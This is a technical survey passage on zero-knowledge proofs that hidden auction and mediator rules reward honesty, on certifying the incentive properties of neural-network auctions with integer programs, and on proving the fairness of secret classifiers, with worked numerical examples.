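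In a second-price auction with a hidden minimum price, the seller must commit to the minimum before seeing the bids. Suppose Alice bids $70 and Bob bids $40. If the seller committed to a minimum of $50, Alice pays $50. If the seller could choose the minimum after seeing the bids, he would choose $70, and Alice would regret bidding honestly. If he committed to a minimum of $30, Alice pays Bob's bid of $40, and the seller proves that the hidden minimum was at most $40.

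Canetti and colleagues prove that such a protocol exists for any rule with a formal proof of the promised properties, under standard assumptions about which computational problems are hard. If both checks pass, then except with negligible probability, the operator settled on a rule with those properties before the reports came in, and the outcome is what that rule gives, however the operator tries to cheat. Participants with realistic computing power learn nothing about the rule beyond the promised properties and what they can infer from the outcome.

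Hiding the rule might even make people more honest. Canetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Guillen and Hakimov on a matching procedure that rewards honesty. Subjects told the truth more often when the experimenters only advised them that honesty was best than when the experimenters also explained the procedure. Participants can have good reason to believe such advice if software they trust has checked a proof that the rule rewards honesty.

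### The two-price rule

Canetti and colleagues show why the property proof is necessary with an example of a seller who offers an item in two steps. The first step gives the buyer a 50% chance of getting the item, at a hidden price s₁. The second raises the chance to 100%, for an additional hidden price s₂. The buyer reports what the item is worth to him, and the rule compares half of that value with the two prices.

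| Half of the report is | The buyer gets | The buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| below s₁ | nothing | nothing |
| at least s₁ but below s₂ | the item with probability 1/2 | s₁ |
| at least s₁ and at least s₂ | the item | s₁ + s₂ |

This rule is incentive compatible exactly when s₁ ≤ s₂. Each half is worth v/2 to a buyer who values the item at v, so he wants every half that costs less than v/2. If the first half costs no more than the second, an honest report gets him exactly those halves. For example, with s₁ = 10, s₂ = 30 and v = 50, he gets only the first half and gains 25 − 10 = 15 on average. If he reported 60 instead, he would get the whole item for 40 and gain 10.

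If the seller swaps the prices, so that s₁ = 30 and s₂ = 10, the buyer who still values the item at 50 does better by lying. If he is honest, half of his report is 25, which is below s₁, so he gets nothing. If he reports 60, half of it is 30, which meets both prices, so he gets the item for 40 and gains 10. Reporting 60 benefits every buyer who values the item at more than 40 but less than 60, because the price is 40 but the rule rejects any report below 60.

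The execution proof passes whatever the buyer reports. After an honest report of 50, the seller proves that s₁ is above 25. After a report of 60, she proves that the two prices add up to 40 and that neither exceeds 30. The buyer can't learn from either proof which price is higher. But the seller can't give the property proof, because it requires s₁ ≤ s₂, which is false.

The exact condition depends on which values buyers can have. If values are always whole dollars, prices of s₁ = 11 and s₂ = 10 are harmless, because buyers gain from lying only at values strictly between 21 and 22. The seller couldn't prove that s₁ ≤ s₂, so she would need to prove a slightly weaker condition, which Canetti and colleagues say their method can also handle.

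### Comparing two sealed numbers

The seller has sealed each binary digit of both prices as before, with a power of g for a 0 and a power of h for a 1. To prove that s₁ ≤ s₂, she shows that at least one of these statements holds for every digit position:

- s₁ has a 0 there.
- s₂ has a 1 there.
- At some earlier position, s₁ has a 0 and s₂ has a 1.

This is how people compare numbers by eye. The first position where the digits differ determines which number is larger. For example, s₁ = 10 and s₂ = 16 are 01010 and 10000 in binary. At the second position, s₁ has a 1 and s₂ has a 0, which would be a problem on its own. But s₂ already has the larger digit at the first position, so the third statement holds.

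In binary, s₁ = 30 is 11110 and s₂ = 10 is 01010. At the first position, s₁ has a 1, s₂ has a 0, and there is no earlier position to rely on. To cheat, the seller would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find an exponent that turns g into a value she made from h, or the reverse.

The seller must also hide which of the three statements holds, since that would reveal digits. Canetti and colleagues build on a method that Cramer and others published in 1994. Suppose first that she wants to prove that she knows the exponent ρ behind a single value C = h^ρ. She picks a random k and sends R = h^k. The buyer replies with a random number c, and she answers with z = k + cρ. The buyer then checks that

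h^z = R · C^c.

Someone who knew c in advance could fake this without knowing ρ by choosing z first and calculating a matching R. The method for several values uses this. With two values, the buyer still sends one number, c, and the seller has to split it into two parts, c₁ + c₂ = c, one for each value. She can pick c₁ in advance and fake the first proof. The buyer's number then determines c₂, so she can complete the second proof only if she knows the exponent. Both proofs pass, and the buyer can't tell which is fake.

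Canetti and colleagues extend the method to alternatives that require several exponents at once, such as the third statement in the list. This is enough to prove any calculation on sealed numbers. For example, to prove that the prices add up to 40, the seller also seals the digits she carries when adding them and shows that each column of the addition is correct. These small examples need so little computing power that a smartwatch could run them.

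### A hidden correlated equilibrium

The 2023 version also sketches a protocol for a hidden correlated equilibrium, which the 2026 version omits for brevity. The operator commits to a table that assigns a joint recommendation to every random seed, and proves that, if the seed is random, every player does best by obeying. After the draw, it privately tells each player what to do and proves that this recommendation comes from the table's entry for that seed. Earlier cryptographers replaced the mediator of a correlated equilibrium that all players know, whereas here only the operator knows the equilibrium.

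Chicken shows what such an operator would have to prove. Suppose there are 30 equally likely seeds. The operator seals three whole numbers: a seeds tell Alice to dare and Bob to yield, b do the reverse, and c tell both to yield. The property proof then has to establish that

a + b + c = 30, 2b ≥ c and 2a ≥ c.

The methods for the two-price rule also work here. Doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end, so each inequality compares two sealed numbers. For the announced rule, all three numbers are 10, and the proof succeeds. For the tempting rule, they are 3, 3 and 24, and the operator can't prove that 6 ≥ 24.

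For the tilted rule the numbers are 18, 6 and 6, and the proof also succeeds. Alice and Bob would know that obeying is in their interest, but not that the rule gives Alice 2 points more than Bob. To exclude such a tilt, they would have to ask for a separate proof that a = b, which the operator could give just as easily by showing that the two sealed numbers match in every digit.

If the seed for the draw is public and Alice knows the table, she can look up what the mediator told Bob. Under the announced rule, she would see that with seed 27 both players are told to yield, and she would dare instead. The operator can prevent this by including a secret renumbering of the seeds in the committed rule.

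The operator and participants can also draw the seed jointly, as Canetti and colleagues describe for randomized prices. The operator seals a random string of 0s and 1s, and then each participant publishes one too. Each digit of the seed is 1 if the digits in that position add up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. If the operator sealed 0110, Alice published 1100 and Bob published 0101, the seed would be 1111. Only the operator knows the seed, and one honest participant is enough to make it random. But Alice and Bob must choose their digits without seeing each other's, because if Bob went last and was working with the operator, they could pick any seed.

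### What a property proof leaves open

A property proof establishes only the stated property, which may guarantee very little. For example, a rule under which the seller never sells anything is incentive compatible and leaves nobody worse off than if they had stayed out. Canetti and colleagues note that someone choosing between two hidden rules learns little from a proof that both are incentive compatible.

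A rule can also reward honesty and openly favour one side. *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* includes a family of such rules in a discussion of secrecy. Suppose a mediator picks the option with the highest total value to Alice and Bob, but counts Bob's value twice. It pays Alice twice the value that Bob reported for the chosen option, and pays Bob half of what Alice reported. Alice's value plus her payment then equals the weighted total, and Bob's equals half of it. Both want this total to be as high as possible, so both report honestly. Similar payments work for any other weights, so participants cannot learn from a proof of incentive compatibility whom the mediator favours.

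In this case, the favouritism is easy to detect if the reports are public. If Bob reported 30 and Alice receives 60, anyone can see that his value counts double. Canetti and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the reports can work out all the weights from a single outcome, unless every participant values every option at zero. They treat this as a leak that the operator may want to prevent, but participants can use it to check for favouritism.

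The main protocol makes all reports public, which is a serious limitation for a mediator that has to keep them confidential. The 2023 version suggests adding secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. This takes far more computing power and requires participants to exchange more messages, which gives them new opportunities to behave strategically. A large enough group of participants could also corrupt the result.

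The operator also needs a formal proof to put into the protocol. For a hidden table, this is straightforward because a program can check every obedience constraint, and the operator can prove that this program ran on the committed table and found no violation. Ten players give 390 million terms, far fewer than the 600 billion values that Solberg's prover handles for one long text.

When a rule is written as code, the operator may have a formal proof of its incentive properties that would reveal the rule if published. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) describe zkPi, which lets someone show that they have a Lean proof of a public statement without revealing the proof. One of their examples is a proof that a secret program is safe. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, does the same for the kind of formula that automatic solvers handle. Such formulas made up most of the work in Barthe and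 colleagues' verification.

These tools don't yet cover everything an operator might want to prove. According to *microlean macrolean*, a report from an MIT course, zkPi doesn't support several features of Lean, including quotient types, which treat different descriptions of the same object as equal. Lean's main mathematical library uses them to define the real numbers, so an operator would probably have to rewrite a proof about real-number payoffs to use whole numbers or fractions.

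Canetti and colleagues regard the need for a formal proof as a technicality, because an operator who knows that a property holds must have some proof of it. Their argument is convincing for a rule designed by hand with its incentives in mind. But an operator can have good reason to believe that a property holds without being able to prove it, for instance because none of millions of simulated lies benefited the liar. Operators of trained neural networks are usually in this position.

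## Verifying the incentives of a neural network rule

Most research on the incentives of trained networks concerns auctions, in which the mediator collects bids and decides who gets what at what price. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced RegretNet, a neural network that serves as the whole auction rule and is trained to raise as much money as possible while still rewarding honest bids. Myerson solved this problem for a single item in 1981, but there is no general formula for several items and bidders. Computing the rule as a table is slow even for small auctions. With two bidders, three items and five possible values per item, a standard solver took 69 hours to find the table, while RegretNet trained in about nine hours and didn't restrict bids to five values.

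RegretNet has two networks, which both read all the bids. The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value she reported for what she gets. An honest bidder therefore never expects to pay more than her winnings are worth to her. But this design does not make honesty her best strategy, so the training has to achieve that.

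Training tries to reduce regret, the most that a participant could gain by misreporting. Let v_i be bidder i's true values, v_−i everybody else's bids, and u_i(v_i; b, v_−i) her expected payoff if she bids b. Her regret is

regret_i(v) = max_b u_i(v_i; b, v_−i) − u_i(v_i; v_i, v_−i).

Under the two-price rule with the prices swapped, a buyer who values the item at $50 gets nothing if he is honest and gains $10 if he reports $60, so his regret is $10. Honesty is a dominant strategy exactly when regret is zero for every bidder and every combination of values.

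During training, the computer draws combinations of values from an assumed distribution and searches for each bidder's best lie. It then adjusts the weights to raise revenue and lower the average regret.

### Why tests understate regret

Dütting and colleagues search for lies by gradient ascent, which starts from some bid and repeatedly makes the small change that would raise the bidder's payoff fastest. The final test runs this search on 10,000 combinations of values, with 1,000 random starting bids for each and 2,000 steps from each start. For one bidder and two items worth between 0 and 1 each, the search found an average regret below 0.001.

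Every lie found this way works, so the result is a lower bound on regret. If the search misses the best lie, the estimate is too low. In the two-price example, the buyer's payoff is zero for every report below $60, where it jumps to $10. A search that starts at $50 and follows the slope of the payoff doesn't move, because the payoff is flat there, and it gives a regret estimate of zero.

Dütting and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough training sample, the average regret of new bidders is close to the average in the sample. This doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem is about the exact regret in the sample, and the search only gives a lower bound on it.

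The error can be large. In *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested RegretNet and two of its successors, ALGnet and RegretFormer, on auctions with three bidders and ten items. They used the same search settings as the developers of all three networks. The table gives the regret they found, in thousandths.

| Search settings taken from | Regret of RegretNet | Regret of ALGnet | Regret of RegretFormer |
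|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

RegretFormer's measured regret was 28 times higher with ALGnet's settings than with its own, which used only one starting bid. But ALGnet's settings gave the lowest measured regret for the other two networks, so no single setting was best for all three.

A longer search can find more regret, but it is slow. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, a three-hour search found a regret of 0.00015, and a 217-hour search found 0.00524, about 35 times as much. Trying every bid is infeasible, since 1,000 possible values for each of ten items give 10³⁰ bids. You et al. speed up the search by first finding the best lie about each item separately and then starting gradient ascent from combinations of these lies, but the regret they find is still only a lower bound on the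 true regret.

In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) show how to detect that an auction rule rewards lying without having to find a profitable lie. They calculate an upper limit on the revenue of any auction in which honesty is a dominant strategy and no honest bidder loses by taking part. They find that RegretNet can produce auctions that would earn more than this limit from honest bidders, so some bidders in those auctions must be able to gain by lying. A rule that earns less than the limit may still reward lying.

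### Covering every lie with an integer program

The operator needs an upper bound on regret to prove that no lie gains more than a certain amount. A mixed-integer program can provide one. This is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. It suits networks built from ReLU units because a ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero, and one binary variable per unit can record which side applies.

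Let a be the unit's input and h = max(0, a) its output, and suppose that a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. With δ equal to 0 or 1, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ U · δ, h ≤ a − L · (1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then allows only inputs of 0 or less. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal a, and the first then allows only inputs of 0 or more. The constraints therefore allow exactly one output for each input, the correct one.

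Suppose a network with a single unit sells one item to one buyer. He bids b, between 0 and 1, and the unit computes h = max(0, b − 0.5). He gets the item with probability 2h and pays h. If the item is worth 0.8 to him and he is honest, then h = 0.3 and his payoff is 0.8 · 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.18. To find his regret, the solver maximizes his gain from bidding b instead:

maximize 0.8 · 2h − h − 0.18 = 0.6h − 0.18

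subject to 0 ≤ b ≤ 1, h ≥ 0, h ≥ b − 0.5, h ≤ 0.5δ and h ≤ b − 0.5δ, with δ equal to 0 or 1.

With δ = 0, the buyer gets nothing and is 0.18 worse off than if he had bid honestly. With δ = 1, h equals b − 0.5, so his best bid is 1, which gives h = 0.5 and a gain of 0.12. These two cases cover every possible bid, so his regret is exactly 0.12. Gradient ascent would have missed this lie if it had started at any bid below 0.5, where the payoff is flat.

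A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases, but a solver can usually skip most of them. It temporarily allows some of the binary variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the gain from lying in a whole group of cases. If that limit is below the gain from a lie already found, the solver discards the group. This isn't guaranteed to work well, and in the worst case the time doubles with every added unit.

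### The first certificates

In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020), Curry, Goldstein and colleagues were the first to apply this method to a learned auction. They had to change RegretNet first, because parts of it aren't piecewise linear. RegretNet turns scores into probabilities with softmax, which uses exponentials, so they replaced it with sparsemax, which does a similar job with straight-line pieces. They also replaced the smooth curve that produced the payment fractions.

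The payment was harder to handle. It is a fraction times the reported value of the winnings, and both depend on the bid, so the program contains products of variables. Curry and colleagues tried a solver that accepts such products. They also tried letting the network output payments directly and penalizing it in training for charging honest bidders too much. The second approach made the program much faster to solve, but the network still overcharged in about 5% of cases, by tiny amounts.

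They also trained some networks to increase the number of stable units, which are units whose input keeps the same sign for every permitted bid. A stable unit is linear over all permitted bids, so it needs no binary variable. The networks had one or two shared layers of 128 units, followed by separate parts for allocations and payments. In the table, the two-bidder rows give results for the first bidder.

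| Auction | Design rules out overcharging | Trained for stable units | Average regret found by gradient ascent | Average exact regret | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | yes | no | 0.014 | 0.019 | 25.6 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | yes | yes | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | no | yes | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | yes | no | 0.009 | 0.014 | 13.9 |
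| 2 bidders, 2 items | no | yes | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |

Gradient ascent found between about half and five sixths of the exact regret. The two averages come from different random samples, of 3,000 and 1,000 cases, but the differences are too large to be sampling error. The first network also earned 0.593 from honest bidders, more than the 0.55 that the best auction that rewards honesty earns in this setting.

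An average regret of 0.019 is small when the two items together can be worth up to 2. But regret was about 0.1 in a few cases, and some people are better than others at finding profitable lies. Curry and colleagues mention Boston's old system for assigning children to schools, in which some parents knew how to game the rules and others didn't. The city replaced it on grounds of fairness.

The main limitation is that each certificate covers one bidder and one valuation profile (one combination of everybody's values). In the one-unit example, a buyer with value v above 0.5 has a regret of (2v − 1)(1 − v). Certificates for values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would give 0.08, 0.12 and 0, but the highest regret is 0.125, at a value of 0.75. A thousand certificates give a good estimate of average regret, but they don't rule out a large regret at an unchecked profile.

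The solver does not also choose the true value v, because the buyer's gain would then contain v times h, another product of two variables. The products in the payments alone made certificates for the one-bidder auction about 200 times slower.

### Verifying all bids at once

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, avoid this problem by verifying a condition that doesn't mention true values. They study auctions of a single item without random draws. Myerson showed that honesty is a dominant strategy in such an auction if two conditions hold:

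- The allocation is monotone, which means that a winner who raises her bid still wins.
- The winner pays the lowest bid with which she would have won, and losers pay nothing.

This generalizes the second-price auction, since Alice again faces a price that her own bid can't change.

Now suppose a network lets Alice win if she bids between 0.3 and 0.5 or above 0.7, but not in between. If the item is worth 0.6 to her, she loses by bidding honestly. She can win by bidding 0.4, and then pays only 0.3.

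Payments follow from the allocation, so only the allocation network needs checking. The solver searches for a set of bids with which Alice wins and a higher bid for Alice with which she loses, while the other bids stay the same. It maximizes the difference between her two bids. If no such pair exists, the network is monotone for every combination of bids, not just for a sample. Guo and colleagues run a separate program for each winner and each replacement, which can be another bidder or nobody, so five bidders require 25 programs.

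If the check fails, the solver returns a concrete violation. Guo and colleagues can penalize the network for such violations in further training, or start again with different random weights. If neither works, they repair the outcome after the bids are in. The solver finds the highest bid with which the tentative winner would lose, and this becomes her price. In the example, Alice's price rises to 0.7. Bids of 0.4 no longer win, so she has no reason to lie. The repaired auction always rewards honesty, though it may leave the item unsold more often. An execution proof would have to cover the solver's answer as well as the network.

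They tested the method on 65 distributions of bidders' values, most of them artificial. Three came from real bids on eBay, in auctions for the right to build Ethereum blocks, and in a US electricity market. In all of them, one bidder's value carries information about the others', which makes the best auction very hard to find. Their benchmark is a rule that ignores incentives and always picks the bidder with the highest expected contribution to revenue. No auction that meets their conditions can earn more than this rule.

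Over the 17 two-bidder distributions in their main table, their auctions earned 0.26% less than this benchmark on average. The best baseline that they could also run with more bidders, a version of RegretNet verified in the same way, earned 2.7% less. With five bidders, their auctions earned 0.87% less than the benchmark, and a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price earned 2.4% less. On the real data, their auctions earned 2.0% less and the second-price auction earned 22% less.

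These results depend on very small networks, with two layers of 20 units each. A program needs two copies of the network, one for each of Alice's bids, so it has up to 80 binary variables. The small size also seems to help with the incentives. The benchmark rule is rarely monotone, but a small network that imitates it can't reproduce the fine detail where it violates monotonicity. For ordinary two-bidder distributions, the first network trained always passed. With three to five bidders, at least six out of ten networks passed.

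Two distributions designed to be difficult needed more work. Out of 100 attempts for each distribution, the best network that was monotone without further measures earned 0.435 on one and 0.452 on the other. Training on the violations and repairing the outcomes raised these figures to 0.444 and 0.463.

Verification takes much longer for larger networks. The RegretNet version has two layers of 50 units in its allocation network, and verifying the ten auctions with five bidders took between 21 and 100 minutes.

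### Designs that guarantee honesty

Another approach is to build the network so that honesty is the best strategy whatever the weights are. Dütting and colleagues did this for a single buyer with RochetNet. Its weights describe a menu of options, each giving the buyer certain chances of getting the items for a certain price. The network gives the buyer the option that is best for the values he reported, so he can't get a better one by lying. In the setting with one bidder and two items, RochetNet matched the known optimal revenue of 0.550 after less than ten minutes of training.

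An execution proof doesn't restrict the weights, but with such a design, honesty is the best strategy whatever the weights are, apart from rounding errors. If the architecture is public and the circuit enforces it, a proof that the committed network produced the outcome also shows that lying couldn't have helped.

With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on the others' bids but not on her own. But two bidders may then choose the same item. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) trains a network to make such conflicts rare, then adjusts the prices to remove the rest. It does this by solving a series of integer programs that make every conflicting option less attractive than one without a conflict. The programs check only a grid of possible values. To cover the values in between, the prices include a safety margin based on how fast the network's outputs can change.

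This takes a lot of computing. For two bidders and two items, with a grid of 100 by 100 values for each bidder, the basic method needs 10,000 programs that take an average of 2.7 hours each, about three years in total. Several shortcuts reduce this to 3,527 programs that take about a second each. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, though Wang and colleagues report results for auctions with up to eight bidders and ten items.

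GemNet earns slightly less than RegretNet, but RegretNet's revenue is calculated partly by assuming that people bid honestly when they have reasons not to. The bounds from Jiang and colleagues give a better idea of how much revenue the guarantee costs. GemNet's revenue is within 1.8% of the upper bound for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7% for three bidders and two items.

Other designs guarantee honesty by restricting the kinds of rules that a network can represent, which can lose more revenue. MyersonNet, also by Dütting and colleagues, sells a single item to the bidder with the highest score, and each bidder's score depends only on her own bid and rises with it. Guo and colleagues give an example in which this loses a third of the revenue. Half the time, Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 0. The other half, Alice values it at 0.5 and Bob values it at a tiny positive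 amount. A rule that uses Bob's bid to set Alice's price can charge her 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, for an average of 0.75. In MyersonNet, a higher bid from Bob can never lower Alice's price, so it can earn at most about 0.5.

A third family, *affine maximizers*, chooses the outcome with the highest weighted total value, like the rule that counted Bob's value twice, and sets payments to match. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) describes a version in which training sets the bidders' weights, the possible allocations and a bonus for each allocation. Training may therefore favour one participant if that raises revenue.

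### From bids to recommendations

The integer encoding also works for a mediator that recommends actions. The check can be simpler than for an auction if the network outputs the probabilities of the joint recommendations and a few lines of separate code make the random draw. With fixed payoffs, the obedience constraints are linear in these probabilities, so the check involves no products of variables.

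Suppose a network for Chicken reads the traffic level c, between 0 and 1, which the drivers also know. It has one unit, h = max(0, c − 0.5), and outputs

x = y = 0.3 − 0.2h and z = 0.4 + 0.4h.

A driver who hears "Yield" will obey if 2y − z ≥ 0, which here means 0.2 − 0.8h ≥ 0. The solver minimizes 0.2 − 0.8h over all traffic levels, with the same four constraints on h as before. The minimum is −0.2, at c = 1, so the rule fails in heavy traffic. If the minimum had been zero or more, solving this single program would have proved obedience for every traffic level.

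The operator can repair this rule without further training. At c = 1, the network outputs x = y = 0.2 and z = 0.6. If the mediator uses the announced rule with probability 3/8 and the network's output otherwise, the probabilities become x = y = 1/4 and z = 1/2, which barely satisfies the constraints. Mixing works because the constraints are linear, so slack in one rule can offset a small violation in the other.

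Verification becomes much harder if the network takes the random seed as input and outputs a single joint recommendation. The obedience constraint sums over all seeds, so the program needs one copy of the network per seed. That is feasible with 30 seeds but not with 2¹²⁸. An operator who wants to prove obedience should therefore keep the random draw outside the network.

Private reports also make verification harder. Guo and colleagues can ignore true values because the right payments follow from the allocation, but a mediator that only recommends actions may have no payments to adjust. The verifier must then rule out double deviations directly, by having the solver choose the false report and the reactions to the recommendations together. This requires extra binary variables, and each program again covers only one true type of participant. If honesty only has to be best on average over what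 the others report, the program also needs a copy of the network for every combination of their reports. With 100 possible reports from one other participant, a network with 40 units would need up to 4,000 binary variables.

The training also has to include double deviations, in which a participant lies and then disobeys. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that incentive compatibility can be fragile when participants have more ways to deviate than the training allowed for. A network trained only against false reports could still reward double deviations.

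### How far this is from language models

Exact verification is practical for networks with tens or hundreds of units. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 3,072 units each, or 36,864 units per token. For a 64-token input, the total is about 2.4 million, compared with 80 in the programs of Guo and colleagues. GPT-2's units also use a smooth function instead of ReLU, and other parts of the model multiply variables or divide by them. The model therefore has no exact piecewise-linear encoding, and the solver would have to use approximations.

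Guo and colleagues suggest training a small network to imitate a complicated mechanism and verifying the small network. This is a good way to design a mechanism, but it doesn't verify the original. In their experiments, the small networks often passed the check even though the mechanism they imitated violated the property being checked. The guarantee holds only if the operator uses the small network in place of the original.

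For a mediator that reads text, a sensible compromise is to have a language model turn each participant's message into a few numbers, such as a cost or a deadline, and have a small verified network make the decision from those numbers. The certificate would then show that nobody gains by changing the numbers, but a participant could still gain by wording the message so that the language model misreads it.

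The operator should also verify the integer version of the network that it commits to. In an auction, rounding the weights can move the bid at which Alice starts to win or even create a gap like the one between 0.5 and 0.7.

Some researchers instead study the internal workings of larger networks. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) examines how a trained auction network represents the economic situation internally, and how changing these representations affects allocations, payments and incentives. This approach needs no special architecture or retraining and can help explain why a rule rewards lying, but it doesn't give an upper bound on regret.

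## Proving that a secret neural network treats parties alike

Someone who has the network's weights can verify that it treats parties alike by solving an integer program. Participants who have only a commitment to the weights need a zero-knowledge proof of the result. The solver's search is usually too long to prove step by step, so researchers look for certificates that are easier to check than to find. For example, finding the factors of 391 takes trial and error, but anyone can check that 17 · 23 = 391. The operator searches for a certificate outside the proof, then proves only that the certificate passes the check.

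Most of this work concerns classifiers, which make a decision about each applicant, such as whether to grant a loan. Researchers define fairness for these classifiers in several ways, and the systems differ in which definition they certify.

### Fairness around one query

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give every applicant a personal certificate. They divide an applicant's features into sensitive ones, such as gender, and ordinary ones. The certificate is a number ε. It means that everybody whose ordinary features lie within distance ε of the applicant's gets the same decision, whatever their sensitive features. If x* is the applicant and x° stands for the ordinary features of x, then for every x,

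‖x° − x*°‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x*).

A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions. Inside a region, every unit stays either on or off, so the network is linear there. To find ε, the provider starts in the applicant's region and keeps crossing the nearest unexamined side until it reaches one where the decision changes. It repeats this for each value of the sensitive features and reports the smallest distance it found.

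The proof covers only the route that the provider took. It shows that the first region contains the applicant, that neighbouring regions differ in exactly one unit, that the provider always took the nearest side, and that the decision changes at the last side. FairProof measures the distance to the infinite plane that contains a side, because calculating the exact distance to the side would require an optimization inside the proof. The distance to the plane is never larger than the exact distance, so the reported ε may be too small but not too large.

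However, the published algorithm only searches for a change of decision with the sensitive features held fixed, and doesn't compare the decisions for different values of those features. Suppose a network approves every man and rejects every woman. With gender held fixed, nothing changes the decision, so neither search finds any limit on ε, and the network gets the best possible certificate despite discriminating entirely by gender. To fix this, the provider also has to prove that the applicant would have received the same decision with every other value of the sensitive features, which takes only one extra execution proof per value.

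FairProof works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. The largest network that Yadav and colleagues tested had hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, with about 130 parameters. Proofs took between 1.2 and 4.9 minutes per applicant on average, depending on the network. Each proof also reveals how many sides the provider crossed, which leaks a little information about the hidden weights.

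### Fairness between groups

Demographic parity is a different definition, which compares how often two groups, A and B, get a favourable decision. The gap is

|P(yes | A) − P(yes | B)|.

A provider can prove the gap on a fixed set of cases, as *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) does for 32,768 mortgage applications. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) goes further by certifying the gap for the decisions users actually received.

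In OATH, the provider commits to a model and proves that the gap on a calibration dataset is below a public limit. It then answers each query without a proof, in about a quarter of a second, and the user sends the auditor a commitment to the query and the answer. Later, the provider proves to the auditor that the gap over all the answers is below the limit. To check that the records are genuine, the auditor picks ν random queries from each group, and the provider must prove that the committed model gave each recorded answer and that each record matches the user's commitment.

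If cheating changes the measured gap by δ, the auditor catches it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − δ/2)^ν.

With ν = 3,800, a provider that distorts the gap by one percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. A single false answer is much harder to catch. If each group has made 500,000 queries, the sample has less than a 1% chance of including it.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid running the model at all. Their system, FairZK, calculates a bound on the gap from the weights and two kinds of population statistics, which might come from a census. For each feature i, δ_i is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ_i is the furthest that anyone lies from their own group's average. The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight w_i, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between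 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. The bound is then

gap ≤ 0.25 · |∑ w_i · δ_i| + 0.5 · ∑ |w_i| · Δ_i.

The 0.25 is the sigmoid's steepest slope. For a deeper network, FairZK applies a similar bound layer by layer, which requires each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The provider calculates the norm outside the proof and commits to the supporting numbers, which the circuit checks. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this is 1,045 times faster than calculating the norm inside the proof.

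The bound limits the gap between the groups' average scores, which can be very different from the gap between their approval rates. If everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02, but a cutoff of 0.5 approves all of A and none of B. A provider could exploit this by dividing every weight in a logistic regression by 1,000. This divides the bound by 1,000 but leaves each decision at that cutoff unchanged, because the weighted sum keeps its sign. The bound limits the gap in approval rates only if the provider approves people at random, with a probability equal to their score.

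### Linear bounds, layer by layer

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, present PANDA, which can handle much larger networks than FairProof. It proves statements of the form

c · f(x) ≤ k for every x within ε of x₀ in each coordinate,

where c is a public list of coefficients and k a public limit. If f outputs a score for each possible decision, c can subtract the score of the actual decision from the score of an alternative. With k = 0, the statement then says that no input in the range makes the alternative win.

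PANDA builds on CROWN, a widely used method for bounding a network's outputs, which works as follows:

1. The input to each unit in the first layer is a linear function of the network's input, so its smallest and largest values, l and r, are easy to calculate.
2. Over this range, CROWN encloses the ReLU function between two straight lines. If l is negative and r is positive, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (r, r). The lower line passes through zero with a slope of either 0 or 1.
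3. In the formula for the next layer, CROWN replaces each ReLU with one of its lines. For an upper bound, it takes the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.
4. It substitutes backwards until the bound is a linear function of the network's input, and calculates the new smallest and largest values from that.
5. It repeats this for every layer up to the output.

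A network with two neurons shows how this works. Suppose a mediator gives a participant a discount if the network's score is above 0.5. The network reads a report t and an identity code d, which is 1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. The score is

t − h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, d) and h₂ = max(0, −d).

The operator wants to prove that anyone who reports between 1.8 and 2.2 gets the discount, whether it is Alice or Bob. It lets d take any value from −1 to 1, so both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1. The upper lines therefore join (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives

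h₁ ≤ (d + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−d + 1)/2.

Both neurons have negative weights in the score, so a lower bound on the score uses these upper lines:

score ≥ t − (d + 1)/2 − (−d + 1)/2 = t − 1.

The identity code has cancelled out. Since t is at least 1.8, the score is at least 0.8, and Alice and Bob both get the discount.

A simpler method would keep only the range of each neuron. It would find that h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1, so its lower bound on the score would be 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and the proof would fail. CROWN succeeds because it keeps each bound as a function of d, which preserves the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be large.

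### Checking the bounds inside the proof

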